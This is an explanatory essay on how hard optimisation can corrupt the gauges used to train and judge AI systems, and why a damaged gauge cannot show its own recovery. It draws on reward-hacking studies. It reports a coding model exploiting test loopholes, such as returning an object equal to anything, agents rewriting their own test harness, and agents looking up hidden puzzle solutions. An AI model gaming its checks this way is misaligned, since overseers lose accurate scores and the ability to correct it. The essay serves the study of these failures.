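# Corrupted measurement channels that stay broken after optimisation pressure is relaxed

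## Goals, measures and optimisation pressure

Developers train and judge AI systems by measures that stand in for what they want. The measure may be a reward signal in a simulated game, a reviewer's rating, a score from a second model, or a mark on a test set. Training hard on such a measure can make the score diverge from what it is meant to measure. It can also damage the measure itself, and some of that damage remains after the optimisation pressure is relaxed. While this corruption persists, a better score no longer means the system has improved.

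*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a training run in which one judge's score kept rising after a stronger judge's score had begun to fall. The run trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to answer medical questions. Medical advice has no answer key, so a cheap model, GPT-4o mini, checked each answer against a list of criteria (a rubric), and the weighted share of criteria met became the reward. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also scored the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs twenty times as much as GPT-4o mini and was too expensive to use at every step. Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the cheaper judge's score kept climbing, to 72%. In a parallel run on science questions, the stronger judge's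 score fell about 22 points from its peak.

Suppose a team notices such a split and decides to train less hard. It can no longer afford the expensive judge, so it monitors only the cheap one, whose score falls from, say, 72% to 60% and stays there. The quality of the medical advice may or may not have recovered, depending on whether the cheap judge still marks answers as it did while the score was rising. The team can't tell this from the 60% score alone.

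### How a system learns from a score

The *true goal* is what the designers want from the system, whether or not anyone can measure it directly. A *proxy* is something they measure in its place. The *measurement channel*, or *gauge*, is the whole path from what the system does to the proxy value people read, including any sensors, code, raters, scoring models or test questions.

A proxy can mislead even when every reading is accurate. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, but whose reward counts only the attic. The robot earns one point for cleaning the attic alone and nothing for cleaning the other two rooms, though that does twice as much of what the owner wants. If the reward counts both the attic and the bedroom, no cleaning plan with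 a higher score is worse for the owner. Such safe proxies are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that once the robot may also randomise freely among plans, a proxy is safe only if it ranks all behaviour exactly as the true reward does, except in the trivial case where one of the two rewards is constant.

*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error on a reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains it with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. The thermostat can switch the heater on or off and earns a point whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target. The rule it uses to choose is its *policy*. At first the rule is random and the temperature swings, but over many attempts training shifts the rule towards the choices that earned points. In a language model, the policy is the model itself, the situation is a prompt, and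 the action is a complete answer.

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) learns the reward from people's choices. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that OpenAI then used, with small changes, for ChatGPT. The team hired 40 contractors to write example answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked competing outputs for 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a *reward model* to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Finally, the team ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 further prompts, using the reward model's score as the reward. No person rates the answers in this last stage. The score comes from a model fitted to the contractors' recorded preferences, and any error in those preferences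 or in the model becomes part of what the policy learns.

Most RLHF in 2026, according to Lambert, also includes a charge for moving away from the starting model. The policy $\pi$ then trains on

$$r_\theta - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they drift apart. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy near its start. A small one lets it go further for a higher score.

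Developers test whether a trained model has learned anything general by using questions they kept out of training. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by customer, so their *held-out test set* contained only prompts from customers whose data the model had never seen. This guards against *overfitting*, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. It gives much less protection against a bad proxy. In what Lambert calls over-optimisation, the model improves at the proxy on new questions as well as old, but the proxy is the wrong thing to improve at. In the medical run, for example, the cheap judge's score reached 72% on questions that were new to the model, but the model had trained against that same judge.

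### Goodhart's law and the curve that turns over

Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops measuring well once people aim at it. Machine-learning researchers who cite the law usually picture a graph with *optimisation pressure*, which is how strongly training or selection pushes a system to score well, on the horizontal axis. As the pressure increases, the proxy keeps rising, while the true reward rises for a while, peaks and then falls.

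Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this curve. Human labels were too expensive for the number of readings they needed, so a large reward model played the part of the humans. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, the team trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels, and then it optimised policies against the proxies while keeping track of the gold score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and the starting model's gold score set to zero, two formulas fitted the results:

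$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Best-of-$n$ means drawing $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty above). Under best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold scores peaked later and declined more gently.

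*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) separates four mechanisms that help explain why the curve turns over after the proxy has helped at first. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for high readings also selects for noise, so the highest readings are partly luck. In causal Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not produce it, so raising the proxy does nothing for the goal, just as carrying an umbrella does not bring rain. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes into a region where the old relation no longer holds, and adversarial Goodhart occurs when an agent deliberately manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the downturn in their curves to the extremal kind. For example, longer answers may be better among ordinary answers, and a reward model that has learned this pattern will keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it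 helps. Well-behaved noise alone would make the gains smaller than the proxy indicates, but it would not turn them into losses. Demski and Garrabrant add that extremal Goodhart may be impossible to see under weak optimisation.

The downturn is common but not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy which is wrong by a constant still ranks every output correctly, so picking the best of many outputs by that proxy does no harm. The harm depends on whether the error is larger for the behaviour that training favours. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) use probability theory to make a related point. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, then the goal keeps rising under unlimited pressure, even though its correlation with the proxy falls to zero. In another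 of their examples, extreme errors are much more likely than extreme successes and large errors tend to come with poor outcomes, so pressure on the proxy drives the goal to its minimum. The downturn can also be slight in practice. *ViCo* (2026) describes a model trained to write code that reproduces charts, with a reward based on the chart's structure. Over 2,000 steps, twice the usual length, that reward and an independent judge's score broadly moved together, and the judge's score fell only from 3.6 to 3.5 after step 1,500.

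### Stopping early

If the true reward peaks and then falls, the obvious remedy is to stop near the peak. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) study when this works by treating true reward as a function of optimisation pressure. They define pressure, $\lambda$, on a scale from 0, where the policy acts at random, to 1, where it is the best possible policy for the proxy. They computed policies at many values of $\lambda$ in small artificial worlds (grids, cliffs, trees and random networks of states) and scored each policy on a true reward they had chosen. True reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of 30,400 cases.

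Their explanation is geometric. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction in that space. Training on the proxy moves the point in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two reward directions is less than 90 degrees. When the point reaches a face of the solid, it has to slide along that face, which still raises the proxy reward but may start to lower the true reward. Each further face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, which is why more optimisation pressure brings more risk.

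A stopping rule follows from this. Suppose the designers can say that the true reward's direction lies within some angle $\theta$ of the proxy's. Every reward function that could be the true one then keeps rising while the path stays within $90° - \theta$ of the proxy's direction. Beyond that, at least one of them is falling. Training should therefore stop when the proxy reward gained per unit of movement, which can be computed, drops below $\sin\theta$ times its greatest possible value. The rule prevented the drop in true reward in every case Karwowski and colleagues tried, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. Designers who overrate their proxy will set $\theta$ too small, and may end up no better off than if they had never stopped.

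In real training runs $\theta$ is unknown, so engineers look for the peak with a separate evaluation. *EvalStop* (2026), which presents a method for halting RLHF jobs on shared computing platforms, explains why the training curve will not show the peak. Training loss falls both in healthy runs and in runs that are exploiting the reward, so no signal built from the loss alone can perfectly tell them apart. More frequent evaluation saved more computation, with checks after every 5% of training saving 24% of the planned amount and checks after every 30% saving less than 1%.

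A KL penalty and *quantilisation* also relax optimisation pressure. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping, in that the gold score at a given distance from the starting model was the same with or without it, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Demski and Garrabrant discuss quantilisation, which means picking at random from the top fraction $f$ of a trusted range of options instead of taking the best one. If the proxy's average error over the whole range is at most $c$, the expected overestimate after selection is at most $c/f$. With an average error of 0.01 and a choice from the top tenth, the bound is 0.1.

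### What the remedy takes for granted

All of these remedies assume that reducing optimisation pressure reverses its effects. This holds in the experiments of Karwowski and colleagues, where each value of $\lambda$ gives a policy with a certain true reward, and neither depends on what happened at higher values. Lowering $\lambda$ from 0.9 to 0.6 therefore restores the true reward previously found at 0.6. The proxy score is imperfect but still useful here, because a team that has recorded both the proxy score and the true reward as $\lambda$ increases can later use the proxy score to identify the level of pressure and the true reward at that level.

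Relaxing the pressure restores the measure only if the policy returns to its earlier state. Restoring a saved copy of the model can guarantee this, but gentler training from the present point cannot. The measure itself must also stay the same while the pressure changes. Karwowski and colleagues keep both reward functions fixed throughout, and Gao and colleagues keep the gold model fixed in their experiments. The cheap judge in the medical run was a fixed model with a fixed rubric, so a team that restored the copy from step 240 could expect both the old score and the old quality to return.

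Suppose that hard training has left the gauge reading ten points too high. The team reduces the pressure until the score returns to 60, a level it remembers as healthy, but the system would have scored only 50 on the original gauge. As the pressure fell, the system followed a different curve from the one it followed as the pressure rose, and the team cannot tell this from the score.

Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas may break down once a policy can manipulate the proxy, and that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between what raters choose and what people want. Yang and colleagues had a similar problem with their expensive judge. A fixed bias in that judge could not have bent its curve downwards, but errors that changed with the policy could have. They therefore examined the answers directly and found template-like shortcuts, which suggested that the policy was the cause.

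Optimisation pressure can change a measurement channel in four main places. In the reward process, a system that can reach the sensors, code or memory that produce its reward may alter them. Skalse and colleagues class this *reward tampering* as a special case of reward hacking. Human raters can come to approve of work that is wrong, or shift their standards after seeing a lot of it. Reward models can pick up patterns from the policy they score when developers retrain them on its outputs. Test sets can leak into training data, which Lambert notes happens most often because developers collect that data from the web, where the benchmarks are also available.

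## What it means for a gauge to be corrupted and to stay corrupted

In all four places, hard training can alter something that the gauge's accuracy depends on. Write any reading as the truth plus an error:

$$m = T + e(s).$$

Here $m$ is the reading, and $T$ is how well the system serves the true goal, expressed on the same scale as $m$. The error $e$ depends on a state $s$, which includes anything that can make the reading wrong, such as a sensor's wiring, a rater's standards, how widely a test has leaked, or a policy's skill at fooling its grader. A gauge is *corrupted* when optimisation has changed $s$ in a way that creates or widens a systematic error. The corruption is *persistent* if $s$ does not return to its earlier condition after the pressure eases, so that the error remains.

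Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, formalise error that depends on the agent's state. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a *corruption function* converts it into the reward the agent observes. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The function then converts every true reward in the shower into 1 and changes nothing elsewhere. In a real case they cite, an agent in a boat-racing game circled a small lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race. Everitt and colleagues therefore reject the natural assumption that observed and true rewards differ only slightly.

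Their corruption function is typically fixed, so the error depends on the agent's position. Once the robot steps out of the shower, its reward is accurate again. Corruption persists only if the sensor stays broken outside the shower or the robot keeps going back.

### What resembles corruption

Random noise also makes readings wrong, but it averages out. JCGM, the committee behind the international vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the part of measurement error that varies unpredictably between repeated measurements. People generally assume that its average is zero. If raters' marks scatter by 5 points around the right value, the average of 100 independent marks scatters by only 0.5. Averaging does not remove corruption, because every reading is off by the same amount.

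A bias present from the start is systematic, but optimisation did not cause it. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example from the testing of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. One grader scored only the episodes that had ended in certain ways and recorded the rest as failures. Fixing the fault raised one agent's measured accuracy from 0.30 to 0.43. JCGM notes that people can correct for a systematic error once they know it. However, a correction worked out before training fails if training then changes the error.

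Corruption is closer to JCGM's *instrumental drift*, in which the indication changes because the instrument has changed, rather than the thing it measures. Hanover College's *Within subjects*, a teaching text on experiments, gives the example of a spring scale that weighs sacks of flour all day. The spring stretches, and by evening the scale shows about 55 pounds for sacks that it showed as 50 earlier. With corruption, optimisation causes the drift.

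A benchmark on which every leading model scores near the top may be accurate. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark *saturated* when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest yet observed. They found saturation in nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks. They point out that saturation on a valid test can simply mean that models have solved the task. Their saturation index compares the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models' scores with the uncertainty expected from the size of the test. Five models that had memorised leaked answers could therefore get the same index as five that had mastered the subject.

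A policy can also keep a bad habit that the gauge measures correctly. Suppose hard training has taught a model to pad its answers, and raters still mark padding down. The score is low because the answers are poor, so the developers can use the sound gauge to repair the damaged policy.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented, for a system scored from 0 to 100.

| Stage | Truth | Error | Reading |
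|---|---|---|---|
| Before hard training | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Under pressure | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| After easing | unknown | unknown | 75 |

The team sees only the last column, which shows the same five-point fall in all three cases. If the whole error of 30 is still there, the true value is now 45, and the system has got worse since the pressure eased. If half the error has gone, the true value is 60, where it began. If the gauge is accurate again, the true value is 75, and the system is better than it has ever been.

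In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) distinguishes two ways a team can miss a failure like this. The blindness is structural if nothing computed from the available signals could expose the failure, and incidental if a check could expose it but nobody has put one in place. A team that has only the number 75 is structurally blind. If it had also saved the system's answers, and a simple script could have found the fault in them, its blindness would be incidental.

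The policy and the gauge can recover separately. The next table continues the invented example. The true value is back at 60 if the policy has recovered and still 50 if it has not. If the gauge has not recovered, 10 of the 30 points of error remain.

| | Gauge recovered | Gauge not recovered |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy recovered** | Reads 60. The observer sees a return to the original level, correctly. | Reads 70. The observer sees an improvement on the original system that has not happened. |
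| **Policy not recovered** | Reads 50. The observer sees a large fall from 80 and may blame the easing. | Reads 60. The observer sees a return to the original level that has not happened. |

The bottom-right cell is the earlier case of a gauge left reading ten points too high. A team cannot distinguish this case from full recovery by repeating the readings, which is a simple instance of a more general impossibility theorem. The reading of 50 is the first accurate one since hard training began, but a team used to seeing 80 may take it as a reason to undo the repair.

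Researchers who survey employees have a similar problem. *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* (Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson, 1980) considers staff who rate their managers before and after a training programme. In *alpha change*, the managers' behaviour has changed. In *beta change*, the staff have recalibrated their scale, so behaviour that used to get a 2 now gets a 3. In *gamma change*, the staff now mean something different by a word such as "leadership". Beta and gamma change are changes in the gauge rather than in the behaviour it measures.

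To detect beta change, Bedeian and colleagues ask people to rate an ideal workplace as well as the actual one on both occasions. A real improvement at work cannot change the ideal, so if a person's ideal ratings shift, either the scale or the concept has shifted.

### Where the damage sits

Whether easing the pressure removes an existing error depends on where the altered state sits.

**Model weights** are the numbers that training adjusts, and they change only with further training. Gentler training on the same flawed score may still push them in the same direction, but less strongly. Even training on a correct score can leave part of the damage in place, as Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) found in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained a coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, against an incomplete set of software tests with three known loopholes, one of which let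 a program pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. After about 164 training steps, the model was exploiting the loopholes in a quarter of its answers.

At about step 180, when the exploitation rate had reached 40%, the team switched a copy of the model to a complete set of tests. Exploitation fell to 3%. But when the team showed the model cheating programs, it could still explain about as often as before that they were wrong, that the old tests would accept them, and why. After 80 steps on the complete tests, the team brought back the flawed ones, and within 22 steps the model was again exploiting them in a quarter of its answers. The gauge had no error while the complete tests were in use, but the skill that would produce one was still in the weights. Training on random rewards returned the model's score on the questions about cheating programs to roughly its honest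 starting level, though a model learns nothing about coding from random rewards.

**Altered code and logs** also outlast the pressure that led to the alteration. Some agents improve themselves by rewriting the *harness*, the program that surrounds the model and runs its tools and tests. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that later versions inherit the modified parts, so failures can accumulate. An agent that no longer has any reason to cheat may still run on code that an earlier version changed to cheat. Logs can preserve errors too. In one archive that *Silent Instrument Errors* examines, a grader had written the correct solution into the list of the agent's own actions in 68% of 2,334 records of airline tasks. A programming fault caused this, not optimisation, but repairing the grader would not by itself correct the old records.

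**Preference data** retains the judgements people made while optimisation pressure was high. If a policy learned to write confident wrong answers and contractors preferred them, those choices remain in the dataset even when the next policy is trained more gently. Developers have to find the affected comparisons and relabel or discard them.

**People's habits of judgement** are harder to inspect. Campbell and Stanley's 1963 guide for education researchers, *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, lists changes in observers or scorers among the things that can be mistaken for an effect of the treatment. Hanover College notes that judges may tire, improve with practice or start attending to something new, such as a diver's feet. Easing the pressure changes what raters see from then on, but their standards may recover slowly or not at all. Campbell and Stanley warn that the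 effects of earlier treatments on the same people usually can't be erased.

**Copies of a test on the web** are outside the developer's control. When a developer stops training for a high score on a benchmark, the benchmark's answers remain on forums and in code repositories, and the next model's training data may include them.

### Path dependence

The coding model took 164 steps to start exploiting the flawed tests the first time and 22 the second time. This is *path dependence*, or *hysteresis*, where the same pressure gives different results depending on what came before. For example, a piece of iron can stay magnetised after the magnetising field is removed, and demagnetising it takes heat or an opposing field.

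A system with a memory does not always stay changed, however. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, study models that change the people they make predictions about, such as a bank's credit model that leads applicants to use their cards differently. The population's next state depends on the current model $\theta$ and on its own previous state $d$:

$$d' = \mathrm{Tr}(d;\theta).$$

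If this map is *contractive*, meaning that it always brings two different states closer together, then repeatedly using the same model leads to the same final state from any start. Easing the optimisation pressure therefore works if the team waits long enough.

In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, each round updates a fraction $\delta$ of the population's state and leaves the rest unchanged. If the invented gauge follows the same rule, and its error would settle at zero without pressure, the error after $t$ rounds is $30(1-\delta)^t$. After five rounds, the error is below 1 point if $\delta$ is 0.5 and still 28.5 if $\delta$ is 0.01. If $\delta$ is zero, it stays at 30. Only the error at $\delta = 0$ is persistent in the strict sense, but a team that has to decide after five rounds could hardly tell it from the error at $\delta = 0.01$.

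Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, looked for hysteresis in Mistral-7B, a small language model. The runs used direct preference optimisation, which fits a policy to people's choices without a separate reward model. Some trained for 200 steps with $\beta$ set to 0.01. Others trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then for 200 at 0.01. Both groups ended at the same setting, but the second did worse on three logic questions, scoring −0.12 against +0.29 (a positive score means the model favours the right answer). This evidence is weak because there were only five runs of each kind, and the second kind had twice as much training, which could itself explain the difference. Pollanen also treats a larger $\beta$ as more pressure, whereas it is usually taken to hold the policy closer to its starting model.

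In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) kept the amount of training equal. Pairs of small networks with identical starting weights learned the handwritten digits 0–4 and 5–9 in opposite orders, then trained on all ten digits using the same examples in the same sequence. After 50,000 updates on all ten digits, the two networks' accuracies averaged 98.5% and 98.3% across five pairs. The networks in a pair still disagreed on about 3% of the test images, and their internal activity had not converged. Two systems with nearly the same score can therefore differ internally because of their training histories, at least in small image classifiers.

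An apparent effect of history may also have a simpler cause. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on harmful financial advice, then on safe advice, then on harmful advice again. The second harmful round seemed to have little effect, as if the safe training had left lasting protection. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and when the team matched the lengths, the harmful advice made the model misbehave again.

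### Sensor resets, misled raters and forgotten tests

Suppose the robot's shower-damaged sensor resets at the start of every episode, so the sensor itself has no lasting damage. If the policy has learned to head for the shower, the error still returns in every episode, because that habit is stored in the weights. The corruption persists if gentler training leaves the habit in place, and it ends if the robot stops going to the shower.

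An agent's memory can carry the habit too. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports an experiment in which three language models played runs of ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing puzzle, with the solution hidden where they could find it. Each game started afresh, except that the models kept their memory of earlier games. The models often needed several games to discover that they could look up the solution, but a model that had done so once almost always did it again.

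Some resets leave a gauge in the wrong state. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, audited τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks by changing records in a database. The benchmark's grader works out the right answer by resetting the database and carrying out the correct actions, and it leaves the result in place. Chen's separate scoring program read the database after the session had ended, so it credited the agent with the grader's correct answer. The benchmark's own score avoids this error because the grader records the agent's version of the database before resetting it. Over 4,320 episodes, correcting the fault lowered the measured success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. Optimisation played no part in the error, so it is a bias and not corruption, but it shows why engineers have to check which parts of a channel a reset restores.

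A persuasive wrong answer may mislead a rater without changing their standards. The rater would still mark a plain wrong answer correctly, and the errors stop when the policy stops writing persuasive wrong answers. Having the rater re-mark some old answers, mixed in with new ones, helps to distinguish this from beta change, because a rater whose scale has moved will tend to mark the same answers differently. Even if the rater's standards are unchanged, their earlier marks remain in the preference data, and a reward model trained on them can reproduce the errors.

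A model that has trained on leaked test questions may later forget them, as some experiments on contamination have found. If further training erases the memorised answers, the test measures that model's ability correctly again, so the corruption was temporary for that model. But copies of the questions remain on the web, and a new model that trains on them can get an inflated score on the same test.

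## Why a damaged gauge cannot show its own recovery

In the worked example, a score of 75 after easing could mean a true value of 75 on a recovered gauge or 45 on a damaged one. The claim that such a score cannot show whether the gauge has recovered rests on three premises:

- The gauge's error depends on a state that optimisation has changed.
- Easing the pressure need not restore that state.
- The team has no other reading of the system.

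If all of them hold, a change in the score cannot separate recovery from continued error.

Bayes' rule makes the claim more exact. For a reading $m$,

$$\frac{P(\text{recovered}\mid m)}{P(\text{damaged}\mid m)}=\frac{P(m\mid \text{recovered})}{P(m\mid \text{damaged})}\times\frac{P(\text{recovered})}{P(\text{damaged})}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. When it is 1, the reading does not change the odds of recovery. In the example, this happens if the team thinks true values of 75 and 45 are equally likely. If experience with similar systems leads the team to think 45 is five times as likely as 75, the ratio is 0.2, and even odds become five to one that the gauge is still damaged.

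So the reading can provide some evidence, but only when the team adds knowledge that the gauge did not supply, such as a limit on its error. If the team could show that the gauge never reads more than 10 points too high, a reading of 75 would mean a true value of at least 65, which is better than the original 60.

### Correcting for a known error

One objection is that many graders have steady faults, which a team can measure and then undo. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to do this for a language model that marks answers right or wrong. Let $\theta$ be the true share of correct answers, $q_1$ the chance that the judge passes a correct answer, and $q_0$ the chance that it rejects a wrong one. On average the judge passes a share

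$$p=(q_0+q_1-1)\,\theta+(1-q_0),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

Suppose the judge passes 90% of correct answers ($q_1 = 0.9$) and fails 70% of wrong ones ($q_0 = 0.7$). A pass rate of 60% then means that 50% of the answers are correct. The judge is biased, but its marks are still good evidence because the team knows its error rates. The formula fails when $q_0+q_1=1$, because the judge then passes wrong answers at the same rate as correct ones. Every mark has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the pass rate is the same whatever the true accuracy.

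The correction also needs current values of $q_0$ and $q_1$. It still works if the mix of correct and wrong answers changes, provided that the judge's marks depend only on whether an answer is correct. Training against the judge tends to break that condition because it rewards the wrong answers that the judge passes. If $q_0$ has dropped to 0.5 during training, a pass rate of 60% means an accuracy of 25%, but a team using the old values still calculates 50%.

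Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how far such values can differ between systems, using $J=q_0+q_1-1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.38 when marking answers from one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and 0.09 when marking answers from another, Gemma 3 12B. Using one calibration for both models could confidently rank the better model below the worse one. The gap on mathematics questions was smaller and could have been due to chance. Fiedler compared two different models rather than one model before and after training, so the support for the premise is indirect. But if a judge's errors can differ this much between two models that were not trained against it, a team can't assume that the errors stay fixed when a model is trained against it.

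### Waiting for the state to recover

The damage may fade by itself. In one example from Brown and colleagues, the $k$ groups in a population learn of a new credit model at different speeds, the slowest after $k-1$ rounds. Once a model has been in use for $k$ rounds, every group is responding to it and older models no longer have any effect. A gauge with this kind of limited memory would recover fully if the team waited.

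However, the team would have to know how long to wait. The bank in this example does not know in advance how people will respond, but it can observe the population in every round and see when it stops changing. A team with a single gauge cannot observe the error separately from the score, so a steady score does not show that the error has disappeared.

Retraining too soon can also prevent recovery. Brown and colleagues describe a population whose next outcome is $1+\varepsilon d+\varepsilon\theta$, where $d$ is the last outcome and $\theta$ is the model's prediction. If the prediction stays fixed, the outcomes settle whenever $\varepsilon$ is below 1. But if the institution refits its prediction to the latest outcome every round, each change in the outcome is $2\varepsilon$ times the one before, so the changes keep growing when $\varepsilon$ is above one half. Later work, such as *The Stability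 of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), drops all assumptions about how today's data depend on past models. A team that knows nothing about how its gauge recovers also has little basis for such assumptions.

### Signs of damage in the readings themselves

The most serious objection is to the premise that no other reading is available, because comparing a set of readings can sometimes reveal errors among them. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, proved this for cases where the true reward varies smoothly and the corruption does not. In their test, an agent moves around a small grid in which the true reward changes by at most 1 between neighbouring squares. One corner shows a reward of 11 and the square beside it shows 7. The true rewards of neighbouring squares cannot differ by 4, so at least one of the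 two readings is wrong. The corner reading is more likely to be wrong because it is inconsistent with more of the other squares.

Their algorithm removes the squares with the most clashes until no clashes remain. An agent trained this way collected a true reward of 64, the best possible, compared with 48 for an agent that treated the displayed rewards as true. The first agent needed 1.8 times as many episodes as an agent that could see the true rewards.

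The method works because the designers know how fast the true reward can change. It would miss smooth corruption. If a fault added 4 to every square, the differences between neighbours would stay the same and no square would stand out.

Contradictions are another sign of damage. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) gave pairs of language models claims such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" together with their opposites. A model that accepts both a claim and its opposite must be wrong about one, which is clear even without an answer key. Up to 37% of the claims that both models in a pair accepted were false, and contradictions alone were enough to prove that at least 11% were.

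Frequent contradictions show that a gauge is damaged, but if they become rarer after the pressure eases, the gauge may have become more accurate or only more consistent. A model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is consistent, so it looks the same as a model that is right. Gorbett and colleagues point out that a grader trained to be consistent will make nearly all its errors in this form.

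### Two worlds with identical rewards

Everitt and colleagues, whose household robot short-circuited its reward sensor in the shower, proved a general version of the problem. They start from a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A *corrupt reward* Markov decision process adds the corruption function $C$. In state $s$ the agent observes

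$$\hat R(s)=C_s(R(s)),$$

where $R(s)$ is the true reward, and it never sees $R(s)$ itself.

Their No Free Lunch theorem states that if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every agent's worst-case *regret* is at least half that of the worst possible agent. Regret is how much less true reward an agent collects than the best agent that knows the real situation.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. Replace every true reward $R(s)$ with $1-R(s)$, and replace the corruption function with $C^-_s(x)=C_s(1-x)$. The two changes cancel, because $C^-_s(1-R(s))=C_s(R(s))$, so the agent observes exactly the same rewards in both worlds. Suppose the robot can either shower or bake cakes:

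| Activity | Observed reward | True reward in world A | True reward in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showering | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Baking | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In world A the shower reading is wrong, and in world B the baking reading is. The robot sees the same numbers in both, so it must behave the same way in both. If it showers for 100 steps, it loses nothing in B but scores 80 points less in A than it would by baking. If it bakes instead, the losses are reversed. Splitting its time equally loses 40 points in each world, which is the smallest worst-case loss of any plan.

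Everitt and colleagues do not find the theorem surprising, because if every corruption function is possible, observed rewards have no connection with true ones. They take it as a reason to state exactly what one knows about the corruption.

### An agent that allows for corruption

Theorem 16 of Everitt and colleagues shows that an agent may do no better even if it knows its rewards may be corrupt and has some limits on the corruption. The theorem assumes an easy environment, in which at most $q$ of the risky states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high rewards are common.

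It then compares two agents. One maximises the reward it expects to observe. The other treats observed rewards only as evidence, and maximises the true reward it expects given that evidence and its prior beliefs. Everitt and colleagues construct a set of possible worlds in which both agents have a long-run regret of $1-1/n$ per step, where $n$ is the number of risky states. With ten risky states, both lose 0.9 out of a possible 1 per step in the long run.

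The second agent fails because it can get stuck in the worst state. After exploring, it settles on the state that looks best given its beliefs, say state 6. But its observations fit another world equally well, in which state 6 has the lowest true reward and the state with the lowest observed reward has the highest. Only those two states need to be corrupt, which is within the limit if $q$ is 2. If the agent is in that world, it stays in state 6 forever.

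An agent can reduce the damage by choosing at random among the states with high observed rewards, a form of quantilisation. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the regret is at most about 0.06 per step. The agent is unlikely to pick a corrupt state, but it still does not learn which states are corrupt.

### From learning agents to people

These theorems concern the regret of a learning agent and include no human overseer, so applying them to a team that reads scores is an inference. The bounds on regret do not carry over, because the team is not collecting rewards and usually knows enough about its gauge to rule out some kinds of corruption. The step where two different worlds produce identical readings does carry over. A person or program with only those readings cannot tell the worlds apart.

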